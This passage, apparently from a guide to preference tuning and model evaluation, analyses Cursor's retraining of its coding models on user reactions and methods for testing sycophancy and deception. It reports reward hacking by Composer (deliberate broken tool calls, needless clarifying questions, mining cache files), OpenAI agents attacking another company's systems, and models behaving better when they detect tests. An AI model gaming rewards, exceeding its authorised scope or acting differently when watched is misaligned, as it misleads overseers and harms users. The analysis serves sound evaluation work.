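OpenAI has since made some behaviour tests binding. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before OpenAI's staff can use it internally. The company introduced them while tightening its controls after its AI agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. In September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

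Both decisions concern models that act beyond their authority. An agent that breaks into another company's systems has clearly done something wrong, but reviewers may disagree about whether an encouraging answer is kind or sycophantic. OpenAI has promised to block a launch over personality even when users like the new version. That promise would be harder to keep if another model like HH won an A/B test.

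## Cursor's coding models: retraining on users' reactions every few hours

Cursor, a code editor built around language models, has used programmers' reactions to its models' code to update those models several times a day. Reactions to code should be a better guide to quality than reactions to advice. A programmer who accepts bad code often finds out within minutes, because the program crashes or gives the wrong result, while the candle-seller may wait a year to learn whether the advice on her business plan was sound.

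### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor's Tab model predicts the programmer's next change. It runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the next change is impossible to predict, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

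Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward for showing the suggestion is therefore positive when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A developer who wants a different threshold *t* can set the reward to 1 − *t* for an accepted suggestion and −*t* for a rejected one.

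This reward also discourages too much caution, because withholding a suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance gives up an expected reward of 0.35. If Cursor had rewarded the acceptance rate itself, the best policy would have been to show only near-certain suggestions, such as a closing bracket.

GitHub had a related problem with Copilot, its coding assistant. *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. Users also later deleted some of the text they had accepted. GitHub therefore began to optimise for the number of characters that users accept and keep, among other measures. Cursor's actual reward also takes suggestion size into account.

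Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which raises the average reward *J* by following this formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; R(s,a)\big]$$

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is what the model does (a particular suggestion or none), and *R* is the reward. An accepted suggestion becomes more likely in similar situations, and a rejected one less likely. Showing nothing has a reward of zero, so it causes no direct change. But it becomes more likely when rejected suggestions become less likely, because the probabilities must add up to one.

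The reward comes directly from the log, so this method, like Echo's, needs no reward model. But the formula requires on-policy data, so Cursor has to release each updated model before collecting data for the next step. Releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79, and users would still accept about 30 but reject about 49 instead of 70.

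That benefits anyone who dislikes interruptions, but it doesn't show how much the suggestions themselves improved. Hiding 21 out of every 100 suggestions, all of which users would have rejected anyway, would raise the acceptance rate by 27% without improving any of the others. No filter is likely to be that accurate, so some of the suggestions probably got better.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's agent, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out users' requests. Cursor had trained it mainly in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes further training on real users' interactions with Composer. They argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent, and that training on real users avoids the errors introduced by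 simulating them.

Each cycle has five steps:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. The new version runs through a set of tests, including CursorBench, the company's own benchmark.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the version and starts collecting again.

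The whole process takes about five hours. This short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, which Jackson and colleagues consider important for avoiding over-optimisation. The rewards are still noisy, and training needs large batches to make progress.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change |
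|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency, the time users wait | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements. Jackson and colleagues don't report confidence intervals, the number of users, the length of the test, the underlying rates or how long an edit had to stay in the code to count as kept. If users normally keep 80% of edits and the gain is relative, about 3,700 independent edits per version would be enough to distinguish it from chance. Cursor presumably had many more, so the missing intervals may not be the main problem.

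More importantly, none of the three measures shows whether the code was correct. The post doesn't cover later defects, security faults or repairs. The reward also depends partly on the model's edits, so the first measure probably overlaps with what Cursor trained the model to improve, as hearts did at Meta.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues disclose two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

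In a made-up example, success earns 1 and failure −1, and the model fails nine times out of ten on a certain kind of task. A genuine attempt then earns −0.8 on average, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. Examples with broken calls are discarded, so training doesn't directly make those calls more or less likely, but their share grows as genuine attempts become rarer.

Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, an honest attempt is better by 0.2.

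Tab's reward is also zero when the model does nothing, but that makes sense for Tab because the user hasn't asked for anything and loses little when no suggestion appears. A Composer user has made a request, so a broken call that leaves it undone is a failure.

The other hack was harder to spot because Cursor wants the agent to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Composer learned to ask them to put off risky edits, since the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. A "quirk" in the reward function, which the post doesn't explain, meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely the model edited. Without a correction, the editing rate would have dropped steeply, but Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

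Meta's character chatbots had the opposite problem with clarifying questions. Users tended not to give a thumbs-up after one, so a reward model undervalued these questions. In both products, a question's score depended on how the developer had handled missing reactions, not on whether the question was useful.

### How avoidance improves a ratio

A model that avoids difficult work can raise its success rate while doing less for its users. Suppose a model makes 100 edits for 100 requests, and users keep 80. Twenty of the edits are risky, and users keep half of those. A new version asks questions instead of attempting the risky edits. It makes 80 edits and users keep 70, so the share kept rises from 80% to 87.5% even though users get ten fewer good edits.

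| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Edits attempted | 100 | 80 |
| Edits kept | 80 | 70 |
| Edits removed | 20 | 10 |
| Share of edits kept | 80% | 87.5% |
| Edits kept per 100 requests | 80 | 70 |

The share of edits kept rises by 7.5 percentage points, although the model's remaining edits are no better than before. Users lose ten good edits and avoid ten bad ones. They may still be better off if undoing a bad edit takes more time than a good edit saves, but the share of edits kept doesn't measure whether they are.

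Nothing in Cursor's post suggests that its 2.28% gain came about this way. The company knew about the problem and was watching the editing rate, and needless questions would probably have led to more dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor could have settled the matter by publishing the number of edits per request for both versions.

A developer can guard against this effect by dividing by something the model doesn't control, such as the number of requests. For Tab, the metric could be accepted suggestions per thousand keystrokes. GitHub's count of retained characters also doesn't rise when the model withholds suggestions, though it could favour long-winded code.

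### Whether users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that hacks are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

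The case for retraining on users' reactions is convincing for faults that users notice quickly. If the agent's code doesn't run, the user will probably paste in the error message or remove the edit, and the next update can use that reaction. Because the cycle is short, a corrected reward can also start to influence the released model on the same day.

However, the two hacks that Cursor disclosed are poor examples of users exposing a problem. The model wasn't penalized for the broken calls, because Cursor discarded those examples, or for the questions, because there was no edit for users to reject. Cursor says its own monitoring caught the questions, and doesn't say how it found the broken calls. Jackson and colleagues also write, correctly, that raising a reward which truly captures what users want improves the model "by definition", but a reward hack is possible only when the reward fails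 to capture what users want.

Hidden defects are a more serious problem. Suppose the candle-seller opens an online shop and asks Composer to write the checkout page. The code works when she places a test order, but it charges customers twice if they press the button twice. She keeps the edit and asks for a page about shipping.

In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain how Cursor judges its agent's quality in live tests. The company measures "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's changes that remain in the code after fixed intervals, and uses a language model to check users' replies for signs of satisfaction. Heule and Katz call moving on to the next feature "a strong signal" that the agent did its job. But a user who hasn't noticed a defect also moves on, and Cursor would probably count that as a success.

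Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Suppose an edit to checkout code causes double charges, and the first customer complains three weeks later. A model updated every five hours could have had about 100 updates by then. Until the complaint, the reward doesn't favor safe checkout code over faulty code. If the faulty code is shorter and users like it slightly better, training will make it more common.

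Experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest this could happen, since rewarding a model for passing easy tests led programmers to accept more of its wrong programs. Cursor's users know their own projects and have more time to check the code, so they may catch more errors. But Cursor hasn't published how much of the code that users kept was later found to be faulty, so its figures can't show whether training makes such faults more or less common.

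Longer tasks may reduce some of these problems. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before returning to the user, who will then judge a complete result instead of a single edit. They expect this feedback to be less frequent but clearer. A user can test a finished checkout page more easily than one changed line, but may not think to check what happens if they press the button twice.

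### What Cursor has changed since

In its later work, Cursor relies heavily on finding reward hacks without users' help. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on simulated tasks, with extra rewards for good communication and coding style. Staff watched for new habits during training and sometimes added a reward to correct them. For example, the model began to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal.

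The company also built tests for specific behaviours. One checks how the model handles ambiguous requests, and another checks whether it edits code when the user has only asked a question. Without such tests, a developer who penalises needless questions might end up with a model that edits too eagerly.

Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise way to correct a bad tool call. One mistake among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward, so Cursor inserts a short hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools. The hint changes the model's probabilities, and Cursor trains the model to move towards those probabilities when the hint is absent. The method resembles training on a demonstration of one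 step, except that the target comes from the model itself.

Composer 2.5 also found new ways to cheat. In some training tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to write it again. In one of these tasks, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor found these workarounds with automated monitoring tools, which weakens its earlier argument that nothing beyond the benchmark can expose cheating in a simulation.

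The announcement of Composer 2.5 doesn't mention training on live reactions, so it's unclear whether Cursor still used the five-hour loop. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build in November. Cursor says it trained a later model, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. Users' behaviour can therefore shape a model through its training text, even when their reactions aren't used as a reward.

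### Testing a model that changes several times a day

A five-hour cycle leaves little time for testing, so each release depends heavily on the automatic tests run before it. Jain (2026) explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that CursorBench takes its tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. A tool traces finished code back to the request that produced it, so each task pairs a realistic request with a solution that an engineer accepted. If the engineer missed a defect, the reference solution may contain it.

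Offline tests can also mislead because a model may behave differently in them than in real use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then tries tricks to get a better reward. On public benchmarks, a model may also be able to look up the answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, which found that the model had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successful solutions instead of working it out.

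Cursor therefore combines offline tests with live measurements. Jain writes that the company looks for consistent movement across several measures rather than optimising for any single one. This makes it harder to mistake avoidance for improvement, since users may keep a higher share of the edits from a model that edits less, but find its questions annoying. It helps less with the double charge, because the user keeps the edit, sounds satisfied and moves on to a new request.

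The slow decline that ChatGPT's reviews can miss could happen much faster here, because a five-hour cycle allows about 34 updates a week. If each update lowered the share of correct solutions by 0.1 percentage points, the weekly loss would be 3.4 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks with 60% solved, the standard error is about 1.5 points, too large to detect a 0.1-point drop between one version and the next. A developer therefore has to compare new versions with a frozen baseline from weeks earlier as well as with the last release.

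Live results for a single version are limited too, since it may be in use for only a few hours. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) gets more from the available ratings by training a model to predict user satisfaction and combining its predictions with real ratings to calculate valid confidence intervals. These were on average nearly 40% narrower than those from a standard A/B test, which would need almost three times as much data to match them. The method estimates satisfaction more precisely, but it can't find defects that satisfied users have missed.

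Some faults appear too late for any test that has to finish within five hours. To find them, the developer can record which version wrote each edit and check the code again after a week, a month and longer. When someone repairs the checkout page, Cursor's tool for tracing code to a request could presumably identify the version that wrote the faulty lines. That version would have been replaced by then, but the developer could add a test for the double charge that every later version has to pass.

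## Testing a model before and after preference tuning

Before release, a developer can catch many of the failures in these cases by giving the old and new versions of the model the same prompts and comparing their answers. The comparison has to measure something other than the reaction that training rewarded.

Suppose the company behind the candle-seller's assistant plans to tune it on thumbs-up ratings. It could test the result offline, meaning without live users, in seven steps:

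1. Write down the desired behaviour and the ways an answer could earn a thumbs-up without it.
2. Freeze the baseline, the prompts, the judges and the pass margins before training.
3. Run the baseline and the new version on the same prompts.
4. Score the answers with judges that had no part in the reward.
5. Test each change alone, then all the changes together.
6. Read a sample of the answers that changed most.
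7. Repeat the tests on checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training.

### Listing the ways to earn a thumbs-up

OpenAI did not test for sycophancy when it reviewed its April 2025 update, although its own rules discouraged sycophancy. A written list of behaviors to test makes such a gap easier to notice. Some entries can come from the earlier cases and experiments.

| Way to earn the reaction | Possible test |
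|---|---|
| Praise a weak plan | Give the model plans with known flaws and count the answers that name the flaw |
| Invent convincing evidence | Ask questions with checkable figures and check each figure |
| Hide a failed tool call | Make a booking tool fail at random and compare the answer with the log |
| Avoid difficult requests | Count finished tasks per 100 requests |
| Treat dependent users differently | Send the same request with and without a profile that suggests dependence |
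| Add pleasantries | Count compliments and farewells in the middle of conversations |

The prompts should also include cases where the suspicious behaviour is right. Some business plans are good, and a model that found a fatal flaw in every plan would pass a test made up only of weak ones.

### Fixing the comparison in advance

A limit on how much worse a result may get is harder to dismiss if the company sets it before training. Once the company has seen the results, it will be tempted to adjust its standards. For example, if flattery rises from 5% to 7% while thumbs-up ratings improve, the two-point increase may start to look acceptable.

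The baseline includes the system prompt and settings as well as the model's weights. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how much one setting can matter. Kaplan tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and then tested whether each copy would say it would take more resources or influence than a task needed. When the model could reason before answering, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers gave the acceptable response only 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained on correct answers, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 percentage points. A developer therefore has to test every setting that users will get.

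Kaplan's comparison with a copy trained on correct advice is also worth borrowing, because any tuning can change a model. The company could tune a second copy on the same answers but shuffle the thumbs ratings. Changes that appear in both copies probably come from the extra training, and changes that appear only in the copy tuned on the real ratings probably come from what users liked.

### Running and judging the comparison

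The model should answer the same prompts before and after tuning, because some prompts elicit much more flattery than others. The developer should also compare two sets of answers from the baseline model, to avoid mistaking ordinary variation for an effect of tuning. When Kaplan did this, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points.

If the reward model overrates charm, using it as the judge will repeat the error. The independent judge also needs different training data. Meta's second preference model had a different design but the same data as the first, and it too gave a high win rate to the version that failed. The company could use people with enough time to check facts as judges, or a language model with a written scoring guide. Software can catch some failures without either, for example by comparing a claimed booking with the tool's log.

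Testing each change alone helps find the cause of a problem, but only the combined test covers the model that users will get. If the combination fails, the company should remove one change at a time. In the illustration of the April update, one change looks much more important when it is removed from the full combination than when it is tested alone. Adding it to the starting recipe raised flattery from 1.5% to 4.8%, while removing it from the combination of three changes would lower flattery from 35% to 14%.

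Next, people should read the answers whose reward rose while the independent score fell, plus a random sample to look for problems that neither score reflects. They should read without version labels, so that they don't just look for the faults they expect from the new model.

Finally, the checkpoints can show where the reward stops being useful. These figures are invented:

| Training step | Average reward | Answers that name the flaw in a weak plan |
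|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 88% |
| 200 | 0.63 | 90% |
| 400 | 0.65 | 89% |
| 600 | 0.67 | 81% |
| 800 | 0.69 | 66% |

The company would probably keep a checkpoint from around step 200 or 400. This is better grounded than stopping at a fixed reward-model win rate, such as Meta's 65%, because it uses a second measurement. But choosing the best checkpoint is also a mild form of optimisation. If twenty checkpoints were equally good and each score had a standard error of one point, the highest score would be about 1.9 points above the average by luck. The company should therefore confirm its choice on held-out prompts.

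### What demonstration tuning needs

Whether developers tune on demonstrations or preferences, they need a written goal, a frozen baseline, the same prompts for both versions, and tests of abilities the model had before tuning. For preference tuning, they also need to look for unintended ways the model can earn the reward, use judges independent of that reward, and compare the reward with the judges' scores at checkpoints. These extra steps matter most when the reward comes from product signals.

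Demonstration tuning has one useful built-in measure, the loss on examples kept out of training. If the average loss per token falls from 1.2 to 1.0, the typical probability the model gives each token of a contractor's answer rises from about 30% to 37%. Because the model never trained on these answers, the fall is some evidence that it has learned to imitate the contractors, but not that the contractors were right. Held-out loss can also get worse while human ratings improve, as happened in the InstructGPT project.

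A rising reward is weaker evidence. The contractor's text is fixed, but the reward model scores whatever the tuned model writes, and training has pushed that model toward answers that score highly. The score can rise because the answers improved or because the reward model overrates them. Testing on new prompts doesn't show which happened, because the reward model makes the same mistakes on them.

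Models also need behavioural tests after demonstration tuning, because demonstration tuning alone can make a model sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three sycophancy tests run at each training stage of three small open models. After demonstration tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

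These models learned from research datasets of preferred and rejected answers, so the result doesn't rule out thumbs ratings as a cause. It does show why a developer should test after every training stage. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% after the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't reward approval.

### How many prompts the test needs

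The usual standard is 5% significance and 80% power. If nothing has changed, the test will wrongly report a change 5% of the time. If the rate has changed by the assumed amount, the test will detect it 80% of the time. When the two versions answer separate sets of prompts, the number needed for each version is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new rates. For a rise in sycophantic answers from 5% to 7%, the formula gives about 2,200 prompts per version.

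With the same prompts for both versions, only the prompts whose verdict changes matter. If a share *b* gets worse and a share *c* improves, the number is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[b+c-(b-c)^2\big]}{(b-c)^2}$$

If 3% of prompts get worse and 1% improve, the overall rate again rises by two points, but about 780 prompts are enough to detect it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists McNemar's test for paired pass-or-fail results like these. With 23 prompts worse and 8 better, the test statistic is (23 − 8)²/(23 + 8), or 7.3, above the 5% threshold of 3.84.

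Pairing helps only if both versions tend to flatter on the same prompts. If each version flattered at random, with the same chance on every prompt, the paired test would also need 2,200 prompts. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces this randomness. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the randomness in a model's answers usually matters more than the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, averaging reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to between 1 and 2. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a sample-size formula that allows for several answers from each model.

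But extra answers and paraphrases don't replace new questions. Kaplan's 180 questions about self-interest were six rewordings of each of 30 originals, so he counted only the 30 as independent. Treating all 180 as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were.

An average can also hide a severe problem in a small group. Suppose that 2% of users have profiles suggesting dependence, and that tuning raises the rate of flattery from 5% to 55% for them but leaves it at 5% for everyone else. The overall rate rises only to 6%. Detecting that increase takes about 8,150 prompts per version without pairing. Pairing could reduce this to about 780 if nothing else changed. If, by chance, another 2% of prompts got worse and 2% improved, the paired test would need about 3,900.

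Within the group, the change is easy to detect. The formula gives about ten prompts per version, and although it is unreliable for numbers that small, a few dozen at most would be enough. The company therefore needs separate samples from groups that might reward bad advice. The benchmarks that missed targeted harm in the simulated-user experiments did not include such samples.

### Pass margins and tests of many behaviours

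Finding no significant rise in flattery doesn't show that flattery stayed the same, because a small test could miss a large rise. A non-inferiority test checks whether the data rule out a worsening larger than a chosen margin. With a margin of two points, the new version passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rise in flattery lies below two. Intervals from −0.6 to 1.6 and from −2 to 3 both include zero, so neither shows a significant rise, but only the first would pass.

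If the true rate hasn't changed, and 2% of prompts get worse and 2% improve by chance, the company needs about 785 paired prompts for an 80% chance of passing. Reducing the margin to one point takes four times as many. Kaplan also reports how large a change his tests could miss. His test of harmful requests had only 35 questions and could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points, so finding no change on it is weak evidence that none occurred.

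The right margin depends on the harm. Two points may be tolerable for unnecessary compliments but not for encouraging someone to take drugs. The company should apply the margin both to the change since the last release and to the change since a fixed older version.

When a developer tests many behaviours, some will seem to get worse by chance. With twenty independent tests at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of the twenty must be significant at 0.25%. The paired test for a rise from 5% to 7% then needs about 1,480 prompts instead of 780. Correction can change conclusions. When *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction.

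Pass margins create the opposite problem, because a good version can fail by chance. If the new version must pass all twenty tests, a bad version is unlikely to get through by luck, so the company doesn't need a stricter significance level. But a version that is no worse than the old one, with an 80% chance of passing each test, has only about a 1% chance of passing all twenty. Raising the chance on each test to 99% raises the overall chance to 82%, but requires about 2.3 times as many prompts per test.

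### Tests for sycophancy, deception and over-reliance

In the simplest sycophancy test, an evaluator asks a factual question and challenges a correct answer with "Are you sure?" SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, uses four increasingly strong objections, ending with a citation, and counts how often the model gives up a correct answer. In other tests, the user states an opinion before asking for the model's. ELEPHANT (2026) checks whether a model giving personal advice accepts the user's framing, avoids clear guidance or validates the user's feelings. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes a debate test that counts how many turns pass before a model changes its stance and how often it does so.

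A model can improve on one of these tests and get worse on another. Yang and colleagues found that, over its whole training, the small model SmolLM3 became less likely to abandon correct answers, with its score falling from 66% to 43%. But its agreement with users' opinions rose from 71% to 92%, and its social sycophancy rose from 41% to 75%. A developer who used only the factual test would have reached the wrong conclusion about business advice.

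A single-question test for sycophancy can miss most failures, because they tend to appear later in a conversation. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who repeat requests, cite their experience and push back over five messages. Another model then judged separately whether the assistant held to the evidence and whether it responded appropriately to what the user had shared. Across eight leading models, between 26% and 64% of the conversations designed to test sycophancy contained a failure. In 94% of the failures, the passage that the judge cited came after the first reply.

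An instruction to put accuracy first reduced GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures from 27% to 3%, but raised its failures to respond appropriately to users' feelings from 1% to 16%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, failures of the second kind rose from 5.5% to 42%. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have counted both changes as clear improvements. The company testing the candle-seller's assistant should therefore check whether the frank answer is still polite.

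The researchers chose the FIGS scenarios to provoke failures, so its rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The test is also too small to detect subtle changes. If the verdict changed on a fifth of its 390 sycophancy scenarios between two versions of a model, a developer could reliably detect only a difference of about six percentage points or more in the overall rate.

OpenAI's researchers use a list of specific behaviours for deception. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) names several, including lying about tools, misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background and concealing uncertainty. Narrow definitions make it easier to check an answer against the tool log. Concealed uncertainty is harder to judge without the model's written reasoning, which outside testers usually can't see.

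The list also covers emotional reliance. The grader labels only the model's last answer, so it can detect an answer that encourages unhealthy attachment but not whether the user has become dependent. The same limit applies to over-reliance on advice. An offline test can show whether the assistant tells the candle-seller to check the lease with a lawyer, but not whether she does.

### How well model judges agree with people

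Agreement rates can be misleading when failures are rare. If 5% of answers are sycophantic, a judge that passes every answer agrees with a perfect human judge 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that passes everything gets 0. FIGS uses a weighted version that counts near misses on its four-point scale as partial agreement. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks whether answers break written rules about undesirable behaviour, and *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classifies how models respond when users disagree.

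| Study | Judge and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| FIGS, sycophancy | 0.75, and 0.63 on a held-out set | 0.60 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 0.52 | 0.54 |

In these studies, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but a kappa near 0.5 leaves a lot of disagreement. The result also depends on the task. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three model judges agreed with one another much more than the human annotators did, but each correlated only weakly with the average human score. Adding more model judges doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes.

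Judge errors also make changes harder to detect. Suppose a judge catches 80% of flattering answers and wrongly flags 3% of the others. A true rise in flattering answers from 5% to 7% is then measured as a rise from 6.9% to 8.4%, and detecting it takes about 4,700 unpaired prompts instead of 2,200.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases largely cancel when it scores both versions, as long as the biases are the same for each. This is a good reason to use the same judge throughout, but preference tuning can make the biases differ between versions. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, tuned models made their mistakes more convincing. If the judge catches only 60% of the new version's subtler flattery, the measured rate is 7.0%, which hides nearly the whole rise. The company should therefore have people check the judge's verdicts separately for each version.

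The judge should also stay out of later training. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that using their judge as a reward model or data filter would train the next model to satisfy the judge's interpretation of ten rules. A good score from the judge would then be little more informative than a high reward.

### Finding differences nobody expected

A list of known failures would not have included Composer's broken tool calls before Cursor discovered them. Automated comparison, often called model diffing, can help find such surprises. One approach gives a language model pairs of answers from the old and new versions and asks it to describe systematic differences. Another uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved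 version of the first approach performed about as well as the second and usually described differences at a more general level.

The internal approach can also compare models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this by looking for features that appear in only one of the models. Such a feature suggests what the model might do but does not by itself establish it.

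An automated comparison of the business assistant's old and new versions might suggest that the new one mentions the user's courage more often. The company should then count such remarks in answers to fresh prompts, because a search through thousands of answers will turn up some differences by chance. If the difference appears again, the count can become one of the fixed tests for the next release.

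### When a model recognises the test

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave transcripts of both kinds to 12 models and asked which were tests. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best.

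Recognising a test distorts the results only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on that is mixed. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model less often mentioned that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased. The suppression may have had other effects too, but this is what we would expect if the model behaved better because it noticed the test.

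*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites mixed results on whether a model's written reasoning about being tested affects its behaviour. In one study, adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models took covert actions. In another, similar changes had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so these experiments don't settle whether recognising a test changes its behaviour.

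If both versions detect the test and adjust their behaviour equally, the comparison may still be valid. But tuning might make the new version better at detecting tests, which could lower its sycophancy score without changing how it behaves with users. Kaplan checked his results for a related problem and found that the questions most like a test showed at least as much change as the others.

### Tests built from real conversations

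Real prompts contain fewer signs of a test than prompts written for one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the method that OpenAI used before releasing GPT-5.5. The new model rewrites the last answer in recent conversations, and graders count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers. After release, the same graders check real answers, so OpenAI can see how accurate its predictions were.

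When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. However, in that check the same model had written both the earlier replies and the new answer. When a developer tests a new version on an old version's conversations, different models write them. Li and colleagues found that a model's style affects how real its transcripts look, and that replacing up to the last nine messages doesn't remove the effect. The difference in style may be small between two versions from the same company.

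The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content alone, such as sexual or extremist answers, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. But for GPT-5.4, the method's predicted rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change.

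One especially large error concerned GPT-5 models that used a web browser as a calculator while acting as though they had searched for something. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual figure was 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product, so a developer has to reproduce the product's tools and settings as well as its prompts.

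Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll generated new answers to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, and the behaviour rates they measured were on average within about a factor of three of those in ChatGPT. The errors were much larger for behaviours linked to tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat's older chats.

Even that many conversations can miss rare failures. A problem that occurs three times in 100,000 answers has a 95% chance of appearing in a sample that size, but one that occurs once in ten million probably won't appear. OpenAI therefore considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks.

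The old version also shaped the real conversations used in the test. The candle-seller wrote her messages in reply to the old assistant, and the test adds only one new answer. If the new version had flattered her from the start, she might have stopped asking about the rent, but the logs don't contain that conversation.

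## Testing with live users: what an A/B test can and cannot show

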